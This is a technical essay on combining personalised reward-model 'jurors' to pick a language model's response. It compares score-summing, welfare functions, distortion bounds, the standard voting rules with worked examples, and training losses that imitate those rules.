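Suppose three jurors score two responses, a and b. The first juror gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the second gives 0.7 and 0.5, and the third gives 0 and 3. If each juror votes for the response it scored higher, a wins by two votes to one. If the operator adds up the scores instead, b wins by 3.9 to 1.3. The choice between these methods depends on whether the third juror's gap of 3 reflects a preference fifteen times as strong as the others' gaps of 0.2 and, if it does, whether a stronger preference should count for more.

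### What a fitted reward measures

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so comparison data can't determine where a juror's zero lies. For a fixed set of items, the data determine the differences only if a chain of recorded wins leads from every item to every other, a classical condition that *ResponseRank* (2025) restates. A response that won all its comparisons breaks this condition, and raising its reward always improves the fit. Personalised reward models partly avoid this problem because each comparison also gives information about other responses with similar features. Their scores are still unreliable for responses unlike any that the person compared.

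The scale is harder to interpret. Freedman multiplies the difference in rewards by a factor $\beta$, which measures how consistently a person chooses, and the data determine only the product. In the example, the third juror stands for someone who would pick b about 95% of the time, while the other two stand for people who would pick a about 55% of the time. A person may choose reliably because the difference matters to them or because they read carefully. Someone whose choices are close to random may be nearly indifferent, or may be tired and clicking quickly. Freedman's training objective sets $\beta = 1$ for everyone, which treats all differences in consistency as differences in how much people care.

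The number of questions a person answered also affects the scale. In the previous section's example, the penalty on large weights gave a perfectly consistent person a weight of 2.1 after 20 answers. The same person would get about 1.2 after 5 answers and 3.4 after 100, and so could have almost three times as much influence on a sum of scores just by answering more questions. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to add up to one, which prevents this but gives everyone the same total weight regardless of how much they care.

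Some causes of a high score have little to do with what people value on reflection. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who notice only some features of a response, or who have a default such as picking the more concise answer. Without further assumptions, comparison data isn't enough to separate people's rewards from their attention and defaults. A strong default can even reverse the order of two responses, making the ballot wrong as well as the scores.

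### When each winner would be right

Response b is the right choice if the aim is the greatest total benefit and a point of score represents the same benefit to every juror. It is still the right choice unless a point is worth more than 7.5 times as much to the first two jurors as to the third. The third juror could be one of the poorer students in the college assistant example, to whom the grant matters a great deal, while the other two hardly notice the difference between the responses.

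Response a is the right choice if all three people care equally and the third merely chooses more consistently. If the operator rescales the scores so that every juror's favourite leads by 3, a wins the sum by 3 points. Response a is also right if everyone should have an equal say however strongly they feel, as in most elections. On that view, the scores would not matter even if they measured benefit perfectly.

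Economists have long debated such comparisons between people. Luce and Raiffa observed in 1957 that there seems to be no outside object that two people could both measure to relate their units of utility. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines utilities as comparable when they share a unit, as prices do when they are in the same currency. A difference in Bradley-Terry rewards has a unit, the log-odds of choosing one response over another. But this unit measures how predictable a choice is, and people whose choices are equally predictable may not benefit equally from them.

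Richer data could help. Halpern and colleagues note that the time a person takes over a comparison can indicate how strong their preference is. They also describe models in which two comparisons per person, instead of one, are enough to learn how preferences are distributed across a population. Those models still assume that the same formula links everyone's utilities to their choices.

### What ranking keeps and what it discards

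A ballot keeps only the order of a juror's scores, so no juror can gain influence through a longer weight vector. But the ballot also discards all information about how strong preferences are, including the relative strengths of a single juror's preferences, which can be measured without comparing people.

The two jurors from the previous section show this loss. The traditionalist scored responses 6, 8 and 3 at 7.2, 3.1 and -4.0, and the progressive scored them at -3.6, 2.4 and 5.1. Under Borda, which gives a response one point for each response ranked below it, all three tie because the jurors rank them in opposite orders. But both jurors' scores for response 8, the compromise, are closer to the score of their favourite than to that of their least favourite.

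The operator can keep this information without trusting the jurors' scales by rescaling each juror's scores so that the worst response gets 0 and the best gets 1. Response 8 then gets 0.63 from the traditionalist and 0.69 from the progressive, for a total of 1.32, while the other two responses total 1 each. But the rescaled scores depend on the slate. Adding a response that one juror scores far below the rest moves that juror's other scores closer together, which gives the juror less influence on the choice among the other responses. With only two responses, rescaling turns every juror's scores into 1 and 0, so a beats b by two to one, as it does on the ballots.

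### Welfare functions

A welfare function combines the jurors' scores for a response, $u_1, \dots, u_N$, into a single number, and the response with the highest number wins. Three common choices are the utilitarian mean, the Rawlsian minimum and the Nash product:

$$W_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i, \qquad W_{\min} = \min_i u_i, \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} u_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

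The minimum takes its name from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off member of a group as well off as possible. The $N$-th root in the Nash formula doesn't affect which response wins. All three belong to a family that Bakker and colleagues take from welfare economics:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_N^{1-\alpha}}{N}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} \qquad \text{for } \alpha \ge 0 \text{ and } \alpha \ne 1$$

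The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. The formula is the mean at $\alpha = 0$, becomes the Nash product as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ grows without limit. *Balancing Act* (2024) uses the same family under the name generalised p-mean, with $p = 1 - \alpha$.

Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The means are equal, but the Nash product is higher for the first response. If the 3 is raised to 4, the second response has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2, but the Nash products tie and the minimum is still higher for the first response. With these utilities, the second response wins when $\alpha$ is below 1 and loses when it is above 1.

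Harsanyi's 1955 theorem supports adding up utilities, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies it to language models. The theorem assumes that both individuals' and society's choices between gambles follow the standard axioms of expected utility, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these conditions, social welfare must be a sum of individual utilities. But Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between gambles, while a fitted reward describes how reliably somebody picks one text over another, so the theorem doesn't justify adding up fitted rewards as they stand.

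The arbitrary zero is also a problem because *Balancing Act* defines its family only for positive scores, and fitted rewards are often negative. Two jurors who both score a response at -2 would give it a product of 4. Adding a constant to make all the scores positive solves this, but the size of the constant can decide the winner. In the opening example, b wins under the mean, the minimum and the product. Adding 5 to both of the third juror's scores changes no prediction about that juror's choices, but a then wins under the minimum, by 0.6 to 0.4, and under the product, by 2.1 to 1.6. Only the mean still selects b.

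*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives an example from game theory in which rescaling one player's utility changes a measure based on the sum of utilities but not one based on their product (the Nash product). More generally, which welfare functions are legitimate depends on how far utilities can be compared between people.

| Method | Add a constant to one juror's scores | Multiply one juror's scores by a positive number |
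|---|---|---|
| Mean | Same winner | Winner may change |
| Nash product (positive scores) | Winner may change | Same winner |
| Minimum | Winner may change | Winner may change |
| Any rule that uses only ballots | Same winner | Same winner |

The minimum is the most sensitive of these methods to arbitrary differences in the jurors' scales. If an arbitrary constant makes all of one juror's scores lower than everyone else's, that juror alone picks the winner. *APPA* (2026), which combines the rewards of different groups while a language model trains, objects that the minimum ignores every group except the worst-served one. It instead gives more weight to poorly served groups and returns to a plain average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal. This still requires rewards that are comparable between groups.

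### An early experiment with three welfare functions

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of welfare function changes how people rate the result. They used a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They recruited people in Britain online and put them into groups of four or five. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. While the group waited, the system sampled its 16 statements and chose one by applying a welfare function to the members' predicted agreement. The members then rated the chosen statements on seven-point scales, for how much they agreed with them and for their quality. Across the whole project, 1,524 people took part in sessions that produced training data and 1,687 in evaluation sessions.

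People agreed more with the statement that had the highest predicted mean than with a single sample from the same language model. The effect was modest. The odds of a higher rating rose by about 13% on topics in the training data and 30% on other topics. Selecting by the mean also raised the lowest rating in the group. In about 41% of rounds on questions that initially divided a group, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

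Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference. In a separate experiment, the system chose statements by the mean, the Nash product and the minimum, and the team used the group's actual ratings to compute each statement's welfare under all three functions. If the choice of function mattered, each function should have chosen the statements that did best by its own measure. The lowest rating, for example, should have been highest for statements chosen by the minimum, and the average rating highest for those chosen by the mean. None of the functions showed this advantage. Only one of the nine comparisons had a confidence interval that excluded chance, and it was the opposite of what was expected, since the lowest rating was higher for statements chosen by the mean than for those chosen by the minimum. One such result in nine could easily be luck.

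The team's explanation is that selecting by the mean already raises agreement among dissenters, so the three functions favour similar statements. The reward model may also have contributed. It learned only which of two statements the same person preferred, so its training did not give different people's scores a common zero. This can change which statement wins by the minimum or the product, but not by the mean. The team assumed "for simplicity" that scores were comparable between participants.

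This is an early result with a model far weaker than current ones. The groups were small, and the team suspected that similar views among participants had raised agreement overall. A more sharply divided jury of thirty would give the functions more chances to choose different responses. All three functions use scores, so the experiment did not test whether ranks and scores lead to different answers.

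### How much welfare a vote can lose

Social choice theorists measure the cost of ignoring intensity by a rule's distortion. This is the highest average utility that any response could provide, divided by the average utility of the response the rule selects, in the worst possible case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the idea to language models. For a rule $f$ and a population $D$ whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, they define

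$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_{D} \frac{\max_x \text{AvgUtil}(x)}{\text{AvgUtil}(f)}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that the rule guarantees at least a quarter of the achievable average.

With ordinary ballots, the loss can be very large. Suppose 51% of people get a utility of 0.01 from response a and nothing from b, while 49% get 1 from b and nothing from a. The majority chooses a, although b's average utility is about 96 times a's. Lowering the 0.01 raises this ratio without limit. Even if each person's utilities must add up to one, distortion grows at least with the square of the number of responses under every deterministic rule. Plurality's distortion grows at this rate, while Borda's is unbounded.

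Gölz and colleagues show that noise in people's choices makes the problem much milder. In their model, a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with the Bradley-Terry probability for a difference of $\beta(u(x) - u(y))$. The majority in the example is close to indifferent, so with $\beta = 5$ it picks response a only 51% of the time, while the minority picks response b 99% of the time. Response b therefore wins about 74% of all comparisons. Because people who care little split their votes, the totals carry some information about how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

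Pairwise results give incomplete information about utility because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the difference in utility grows. Raising the difference from 0 to 0.1 moves the probability much more than raising it from 0.9 to 1, so a vote gives too much weight to weak preferences. Suppose $\beta = 4.6$, the value at which a person has a 1% chance of picking their worst response over their best. About 19% of people get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from the others. The other 81% get 0 from a and 0.1 from each of the others. Every pair of responses then splits 50-50, so pairwise results alone don't show that a's average utility is 2.3 times that of any other response.

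With $c = (1 + e^{-\beta})/(1 - e^{-\beta})$, which is close to 1 unless $\beta$ is small, the worst-case distortions are as follows:

| Rule | Distortion | At $\beta \approx 4.6$ | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | exactly $c\beta/2$ | 2.34 | Gölz and colleagues |
| Borda | at most $(c\beta/2)^2$ | 5.5 | Gölz and colleagues |
| Borda and Copeland | at most $c\beta$ | 4.7 | Alipour and Goyal |
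| Plurality, 16 responses | at least about 7 | 7 | Alipour and Goyal |

The maximal lotteries rule gives each response a probability, chosen so that no other lottery beats this one on average in head-to-head comparisons. Copeland picks the response that wins the most head-to-head comparisons. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) gives the stronger bound for Borda. Plurality does badly in that paper's model because several good responses can split the first-place votes and let a worse one win.

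Gölz and colleagues also prove that $c\beta/2$ is the best possible guarantee if each person supplies one comparison. With more comparisons per person, the same limit holds for any rule that rarely selects a response that loses to all the others, including Borda and maximal lotteries.

### Whether the bounds apply to a jury

Standard training with a pooled reward model corresponds to Borda only when there is no limit on how far the language model can move from its starting point. In practice, developers set a limit, and Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$, and that it is unbounded if the comparison pairs come from an unfavourable distribution. A jury can choose any response on the slate, so this source of loss does not affect the vote itself. However, the guarantee compares the winner only with the best response on the slate.

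The results in the table also assume a very large number of people, drawn independently from the population. A jury of thirty picked at random from a representative pool is drawn independently, but it is small enough that chance can easily change a close result.

The assumption about noise fails. A person who is nearly indifferent picks answer a 55% of the time, but a juror built to represent that person ranks a first every time, because the procedure sorts the scores. Sorting removes the randomness that produced the better bounds. If the scores are accurate, the classical setting applies, and Borda's distortion has no limit. Errors in fitting the jurors add some randomness, but the theorems don't cover such errors.

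The operator could put the randomness back by splitting each juror's vote according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities. In the opening example, the first two jurors would each give response a 0.55 of a vote, and the third would give it 0.05. Response b would then win by 62% to 38%, whereas response a wins with ordinary ballots. The bound would still depend on the spread of the scores. If the fitted scores are taken at face value, $\beta$ is the widest gap between any juror's best and worst responses. The traditionalist's gap is 11.2, so even maximal lotteries would guarantee less than a fifth of the achievable average.

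Fractional votes also rely on the scale of the scores. The theorems use the same $\beta$ for everyone, which assumes that equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences. Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated choices by one person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant, and that selecting the response with the highest total would then give a distortion of 1. A personalised reward model tries to estimate those utilities from fewer choices, so apart from fitting errors, an operator who accepts the assumption would do best to add up the scores instead of holding a vote.

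Distortion theory therefore gives little support for counting the jurors' ranks instead of their scores. A better reason to count ranks is that nobody has established a common scale for the scores. Both methods use the same table of scores, so an operator who is unsure about the scale can find both winners with almost no extra computation and examine the prompts where they differ.

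## How each voting rule picks a winner

An operator who decides to count ranks still has to choose a voting rule. The example by Conitzer and colleagues, a profile of 23 ballots over three responses, shows how much depends on that choice:

| Number of jurors | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

On these ballots, Borda picks C, instant runoff picks A, and ranked pairs picks B. Plurality, Copeland, minimax and Schulze are four other well-known rules. One can apply all seven by hand to a profile this small. For larger profiles, there is a free Python library with dozens of voting methods, which *pref_voting* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) describes. Each method takes the ballots and returns a list of winners, with more than one entry if there is a tie.

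### Plurality and instant runoff

Plurality counts only first-place votes. B has 9, A has 8 and C has 6, so B wins, although 14 of the 23 jurors ranked another response first. With sixteen responses to choose from, thirty jurors can split their first-place votes so widely that a response wins with only three.

Instant runoff also starts from first places, but it removes weak responses and counts again:

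1. Count how many ballots have each remaining response at the top.
2. If one response is at the top of more than half the ballots, it wins.
3. Otherwise, remove the response with the fewest top places, move the responses below it up, and return to step 1.

No response reaches 12 votes in the first count, so C is eliminated with 6. The votes of the four jurors who ranked C, A, B now go to A, and those of the two who ranked C, B, A go to B. A wins by 12 to 11. The rule never compares C with A alone, although 15 of the 23 jurors prefer C to A.

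The result depends on how the rule chooses which response to remove. The documentation for pref_voting's *Iterative Methods* compares instant runoff with Coombs, which removes the response ranked last most often. In this profile, A is ranked last 11 times, B 8 times and C 4 times, so Coombs removes A. B then beats C by 13 to 10.

Ties for the fewest first places can also decide the outcome. The standard instant runoff in pref_voting removes all the tied responses at once. In the necklace example from the first section, three jurors rank the replies A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. B and C tie with two first places each, so the library's version removes both and A wins, even though four of the seven jurors rank it last. If the operator removes only one of the two, the other beats A by 4 to 3. "Parallel-universe" tie-breaking instead tries every possible order of removal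 and returns each response that wins in at least one of them. Here it returns B and C, and the operator still has to choose between them.

### Borda

Borda uses the whole ballot. With $k$ responses, a juror gives $k-1$ points to their first choice, $k-2$ to their second and so on, down to 0 for the last. If $\text{rank}_j(a)$ is the place of response $a$ on juror $j$'s ballot and $n(a,b)$ is the number of jurors who rank $a$ above $b$, then

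$$\text{Borda}(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(k - \text{rank}_j(a)\right) = \sum_{b \neq a} n(a,b)$$

The two sums are equal because a juror's points for $a$ are the number of responses ranked below it. In the 23-juror profile:

- A has 8 first places and 4 second places, which give $8 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 20$ points.
- B has 9 first places and 6 second places, which give $9 \times 2 + 6 \times 1 = 24$ points.
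- C has 6 first places and 13 second places, which give $6 \times 2 + 13 \times 1 = 25$ points.

C wins despite having the fewest first places, because only four jurors put it last. The second sum gives C the same total, since 15 jurors rank it above A and 10 rank it above B.

A response can also lose under Borda even when most jurors rank it first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue gets 6 and green gets 2, so red wins although three of the five rank blue first. Green cannot win, but including it changes the result. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 points to 2. Adding green gives red five more points, because everyone ranks red above green, and blue only three.

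### Why a pooled reward model acts like a Borda count

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the colours to criticise standard training with a pooled reward model, because such a model would also favour red. This follows from the theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues mentioned in the first section. It states that the fitted reward of $a$ is higher than that of $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda score. The theorem has four conditions:

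- The number of comparisons is unlimited, so the data show exactly what share of choices each response wins against each other one.
- The pairs for comparison come uniformly at random from all possible pairs.
- The model can give every response any reward, independently of the others.
- Training includes a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps the best fit finite even if some response never loses.

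Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $a$ to $b$, and count a response's comparison with itself as one half. At the best fit, a small change in $r(a)$ can't reduce the training loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the actual average, which is the Borda score on a different scale. The left side is the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so a response with a higher actual average must have a higher reward. The penalty on large rewards adds another term that increases with $r(a)$, so the order stays the same. The equation is much older than language models, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician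 Ernst Zermelo.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the 23-juror profile gives rewards of about -0.17 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.12 for C, the same order as the Borda totals. The model predicts that A wins 44% of comparisons with B and 43% of those with C. The true figures are 52% and 35%. Both pairs average 43.5%, as the equation requires, but the model wrongly predicts that B wins most comparisons with A. It also predicts that C beats B 51% of the time, although 13 of the 23 jurors prefer B.

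Under these conditions, best-of-N with the pooled model and a jury that votes by Borda both return C. An operator who replaces a pooled model with a Borda jury may therefore find that the answers change little. Any difference would have to arise because real training departs from the theorem's assumptions or because real juries differ from the population.

One such departure comes from how the comparison texts are sampled. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for any distribution of comparison texts, where the score is the average win rate against an opponent drawn from that distribution. Suppose that response B makes up half of the texts in the training comparisons, and A and C make up a quarter each. The average win rates are then 51.1% for B, 50.5% for C and 47.3% for A, so the pooled model now puts B first, and more data would not change this. In a jury vote, the opponents are the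 other responses on the slate, so the composition of the slate matters instead. A later section discusses the effect of near-duplicates on the slate.

Inconsistency in a person's choices also makes a difference, because the pooled model's training data include it but the juror's ballot does not.

Real reward models also can't set each response's reward independently, because the same parameters score every response. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, for some populations, a model whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best fit can reverse a unanimous preference if that improves the fit on pairs that are more frequent or differ more in their features. If every juror prefers one response to another, a Borda count on their ballots always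 ranks the preferred response higher, because it gets more points from each juror.

### Copeland and minimax

The remaining rules start from head-to-head contests. For each pair of responses $a$ and $b$, the program counts the jurors who rank $a$ above $b$, written $n(a,b)$, and those who rank $b$ above $a$, written $n(b,a)$. The margin $m(a,b) = n(a,b) - n(b,a)$ is positive if $a$ wins.

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
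|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12 to 11 | A by 1 |
| B against C | 13 to 10 | B by 3 |
| C against A | 15 to 8 | C by 7 |

The responses form a majority cycle when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can happen even when each juror's own ranking is consistent. A response that beats every other response is called a Condorcet winner. Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all select the Condorcet winner when there is one, so they can disagree only when there isn't.

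Copeland counts the contests that each response wins, with half a point for a tied contest:

$$\text{Copeland}(a) = \#\{b \neq a : m(a,b) > 0\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{b \neq a : m(a,b) = 0\}$$

Here every response has one win and one defeat, so all three tie. The rule counts C's clear win over A the same as A's single-vote win over B. Ignoring margins makes ties common, because a response's score can only be one of a few whole or half numbers. One solution is to use margins only to break ties. A rule in pref_voting's *Margin Methods* does this by picking, from the responses with the most wins, the one with the smallest loss, which in this profile is B.

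A contest between two responses can't end in a tie if an odd number of jurors rank every response, but ties are fairly common with an even number. If a population is evenly divided between two responses, a random jury of 30 will split 15 to 15 about one time in seven. Adding one more juror prevents these ties.

Minimax looks at each response's worst defeat and picks the response for which that defeat is smallest:

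$$\text{winner} = \arg\min_a \, \max_{b \neq a} \, m(b,a)$$

B wins because its worst defeat is by 1, while C's is by 3 and A's is by 7. Equivalently, the rule picks the response that would need the fewest extra jurors, all ranking it first, to win every contest. B would need two, C four and A eight.

Two responses tie under minimax when their worst defeats are equal. In an example from the documentation for pref_voting's *Margin Methods*, with seven ballots and four candidates, two candidates share the lead because neither loses any contest by more than one vote. One beats the other 4 to 3, so the operator could break the tie with their direct contest.

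### Ranked pairs and Schulze

Ranked pairs builds a complete ranking from the strongest majorities:

1. List all the head-to-head victories, from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Take each victory in turn and lock it in, unless it would form a cycle with the victories already locked in. In that case, skip it.
3. Return the response that no locked victory goes against.

The largest victory in the profile is C over A, by 7, so the rule locks it in first. It then locks in B over C, by 3, which creates no conflict. A's victory over B, by 1, would create a cycle with these two, so the rule skips it. The final ranking is B, C, A, and B wins.

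Schulze also gives more weight to large majorities, but it compares chains of victories. A path from $a$ to $b$ is a sequence of responses that starts with $a$ and ends with $b$, in which each response beats the next. Its strength is the smallest margin along the way. The strength of $a$ over $b$ is the strength of the best path:

$$s(a,b) = \max_{\text{paths from } a \text{ to } b} \; \min_{\text{steps } x \to y} \; m(x,y)$$

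with $s(a,b) = 0$ if there is no path. Response $a$ wins if $s(a,b) \ge s(b,a)$ for every other response $b$.

| From | To | Strongest path | Margins along it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A → B | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | B → C → A | 3, 7 | 3 |
| B | C | B → C | 3 | 3 |
| C | B | C → A → B | 7, 1 | 1 |
| C | A | C → A | 7 | 7 |
| A | C | A → B → C | 1, 3 | 1 |

B loses to A directly, but its path to A through C has strength 3, while A's path to B has strength 1. B also leads C by 3 to 1 in path strength, so B wins. C leads A by 7 to 1, so the full order is B, C, A.

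With three responses and no equal margins, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze always agree. If the three responses form a cycle, each rule in effect disregards the narrowest victory. With four or more responses, the rules can disagree. Suppose that 15 jurors rank responses A, B, C and D. Two jurors have each of the ballots DABC, DBCA and DCAB, and three have each of ABCD, BCAD and CABD. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 10 to 5. D loses to all three, but only by 9 to 6. Minimax elects D, because its worst defeat is by 3 votes and the worst defeat of each other response is by 5, although nine of the 15 jurors rank D last. Ranked pairs and Schulze can't elect D, because it loses to every other response.

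In that example, A, B and C tie under Schulze because the paths between them all have strength 5. Under ranked pairs, the three largest victories have equal margins, so the winner depends on which of them the program processes first. A wins if it processes A over B and then B over C, while other orders make B or C the winner.

The disagreement in the 23-juror profile is also fragile, because most of it depends on how one juror orders the bottom two responses. If one of the four jurors who rank C, A, B swaps A and B, then B beats A by 12 to 11 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all elect it. Instant runoff switches from A to B, plurality still elects B, and B and C tie under Borda with 25 points each. Fitted jurors can make this kind of error, and Freedman's typically had four to six of 45 pairs in the wrong order.

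### Running cost and ties

All seven rules take very little computation. The table below gives the rough number of elementary steps each rule takes in a straightforward program, starting from the finished ballots of $N = 30$ jurors.

| Rule | Steps in general | 10 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | $N$ | 30 | 30 |
| Borda | $Nk$ | 300 | 3,000 |
| Instant runoff | $Nk + k^2/2$ | 350 | 8,000 |
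| Copeland, minimax | $Nk(k-1)/2$ | 1,350 | 150,000 |
| Schulze | the same, plus $k^3$ | 2,350 | 1.1 million |
| Ranked pairs | the same as Copeland, plus at most about $k^4/8$ | 2,300 | 12 million |

The head-to-head rules take more computation because they compare every pair of responses on every ballot. Ranked pairs then checks each victory against all those it has already locked in. Even so, 12 million steps is less than a thousandth of the arithmetic that a language model with eight billion parameters needs to produce one token (a word or piece of a word). The amount of computation is therefore no reason to prefer one rule to another.

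Schulze is cheap only with the right algorithm. One routine in pref_voting lists every path between two responses and takes the best. With ten responses, there are 109,601 conceivable routes from one to another, and with a hundred the number has 155 digits. The library's default is a variant of the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, a standard method for finding the best routes in a network. It takes each response $c$ in turn as a possible stop between $a$ and $b$ and updates

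$$s(a,b) \leftarrow \max\big(s(a,b),\; \min(s(a,c),\, s(c,b))\big)$$

After it has tried every $c$, all the strengths are correct.

Handling ties thoroughly can be much harder than finding a single winner. In *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking*, Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) studied ranked pairs and single transferable vote, the family of rules that includes instant runoff. For both, finding every response that could win under some way of breaking the ties is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Wang and colleagues developed search methods that skip branches which can't produce new winners. With ten responses this search should rarely be a problem, but an operator with a hundred responses and many ties might have to use only one order of removal.

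The simplest general way to break a tie is to choose at random among the tied responses. If the language model drew the responses independently, choosing the one it produced first is equivalent, because each tied response was equally likely to come first. This method also gives the same answer if the operator repeats the count. The operator could instead break the tie using the jurors' scores, but that brings back the problem of comparing scores between jurors.

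Ties can also appear within a ballot if a juror gives two responses exactly the same score, as happens with identical texts. The library has a separate profile type for such ballots. If an operator sorted the scores without checking for equal values, the order of tied responses would depend on the sorting program and might be the same for every juror.

### Training losses that imitate other rules

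A pooled reward model acts like Borda because of how its training loss treats disagreement, so a different loss, or different labels, can make it imitate another rule. The simplest change is the common practice of training on the majority's choice for each pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, analysed the resulting loss:

$$\min_r \; \sum_{a \neq b} \mathbf{1}\left[p(a,b) > \tfrac{1}{2}\right] \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}\right)$$

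The bracket is 1 if a majority prefers $a$ and 0 otherwise. Xiao and colleagues proved that the fitted rewards then follow the Copeland order. This is because majority labels replace every $p(a,b)$ in the equation from the proof of the Borda theorem with 0 or 1, so the right side becomes the share of contests that a response wins.

In the colour example, such a model would rank blue first, then red, then green. In the 23-juror profile, it would give A, B and C equal rewards, so best-of-N would have no basis for choosing between them. Labels without cycles never contradict one another, so training on them needs a penalty or an early stop to keep the rewards finite.

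Xiao and colleagues suggest that this explains why standard training works well in practice. If only one person judges each pair, every label is already 0 or 1, and standard training also counts wins. It then finds the Condorcet winner if the recorded labels contain one, but one person's label may not match what most people prefer. If a randomly chosen juror judged each pair in the 23-juror profile, C would win both its contests 28% of the time, B 27% and A 18%, and otherwise the labels would form a cycle. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts, so single judgements on similar pairs probably act much like several judgements on one pair, which brings the model back towards Borda.

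Other losses aim to reproduce a voting rule from individual choices, without a majority vote on the labels. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes one for Copeland and one for Kemeny. Kemeny picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the jurors, counting one disagreement each time a juror orders two responses differently from the ranking. In the 23-juror profile, the ranking B, C, A has 30 disagreements out of a possible 69, the fewest of the six rankings, so Kemeny also elects B.

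For one comparison, let $\Delta$ be the reward of the response that the person preferred minus the reward of the other one. The Kemeny loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/\tau}}$$

When $\tau$ is small, this is close to 1 if the model orders the pair against the person's choice and close to 0 if it agrees, so the sum over all comparisons roughly counts disagreements. The ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty keeps growing as the model becomes more wrong, so a few large errors can outweigh many small ones, whereas the Kemeny loss levels off. But the Kemeny loss is also nearly flat where the model is confidently wrong, so gradient-based training makes little progress there and may fail to correct such errors. The proofs by An and colleagues concern the best possible fit and do not show that training will reach it.

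Their Copeland loss has weaker theoretical support. It uses a function of $\Delta$ that levels off at both ends, plus a small penalty on large differences. They prove that the best fit for a single pair of responses favours the one the majority prefers, but they don't prove that rewards fitted to many pairs follow the number of contests each response wins. As the levelling-off becomes sharper, the expected loss again counts disagreements, apart from the small penalty, so the method approaches Kemeny instead of Copeland. The two rules select the same response whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so simulations may not easily reveal the difference.

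An and colleagues tested both losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, fitting one number per alternative instead of training a neural network. The Copeland loss reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but not when contests were nearly tied. The Kemeny loss came closer to the Kemeny ranking than ordinary Bradley-Terry training did. These results don't show how the losses would perform on a reward model that reads text. The operator of a jury doesn't need such an approximation, because they have every ballot and can apply the chosen rule directly.

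## What each rule guarantees and what it gives up

Social choice theorists compare voting rules by writing down properties that a good rule should have and proving which rules have them. Seven properties matter most for choosing a response:

- Unanimity, or the Pareto principle: if every juror ranks $a$ above $b$, then $b$ does not win.
- Majority winner: a response that more than half the jurors rank first wins.
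- Condorcet winner: if the slate has a Condorcet winner, it wins.
- Condorcet loser: a response that loses to every other response head to head does not win.
- Monotonicity: if $a$ wins and some jurors then move $a$ up their ballots, leaving the other responses in the same order, $a$ still wins.
- Participation: adding a juror who ranks $a$ above $b$ never changes the winner from $a$ to $b$.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if $a$ wins and $b$ does not, $b$ cannot become the winner unless some juror changes the order of $a$ and $b$.

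| Rule | Unanimity | Majority winner | Condorcet winner | Condorcet loser | Monotonicity | Participation | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Instant runoff | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Borda | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Copeland | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minimax | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
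| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Schulze | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

A "yes" means that the property holds for every possible profile, and a "no" means that at least one profile breaks it. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) formally defines most of these properties, and *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) proves many of the entries for the Schulze rule.

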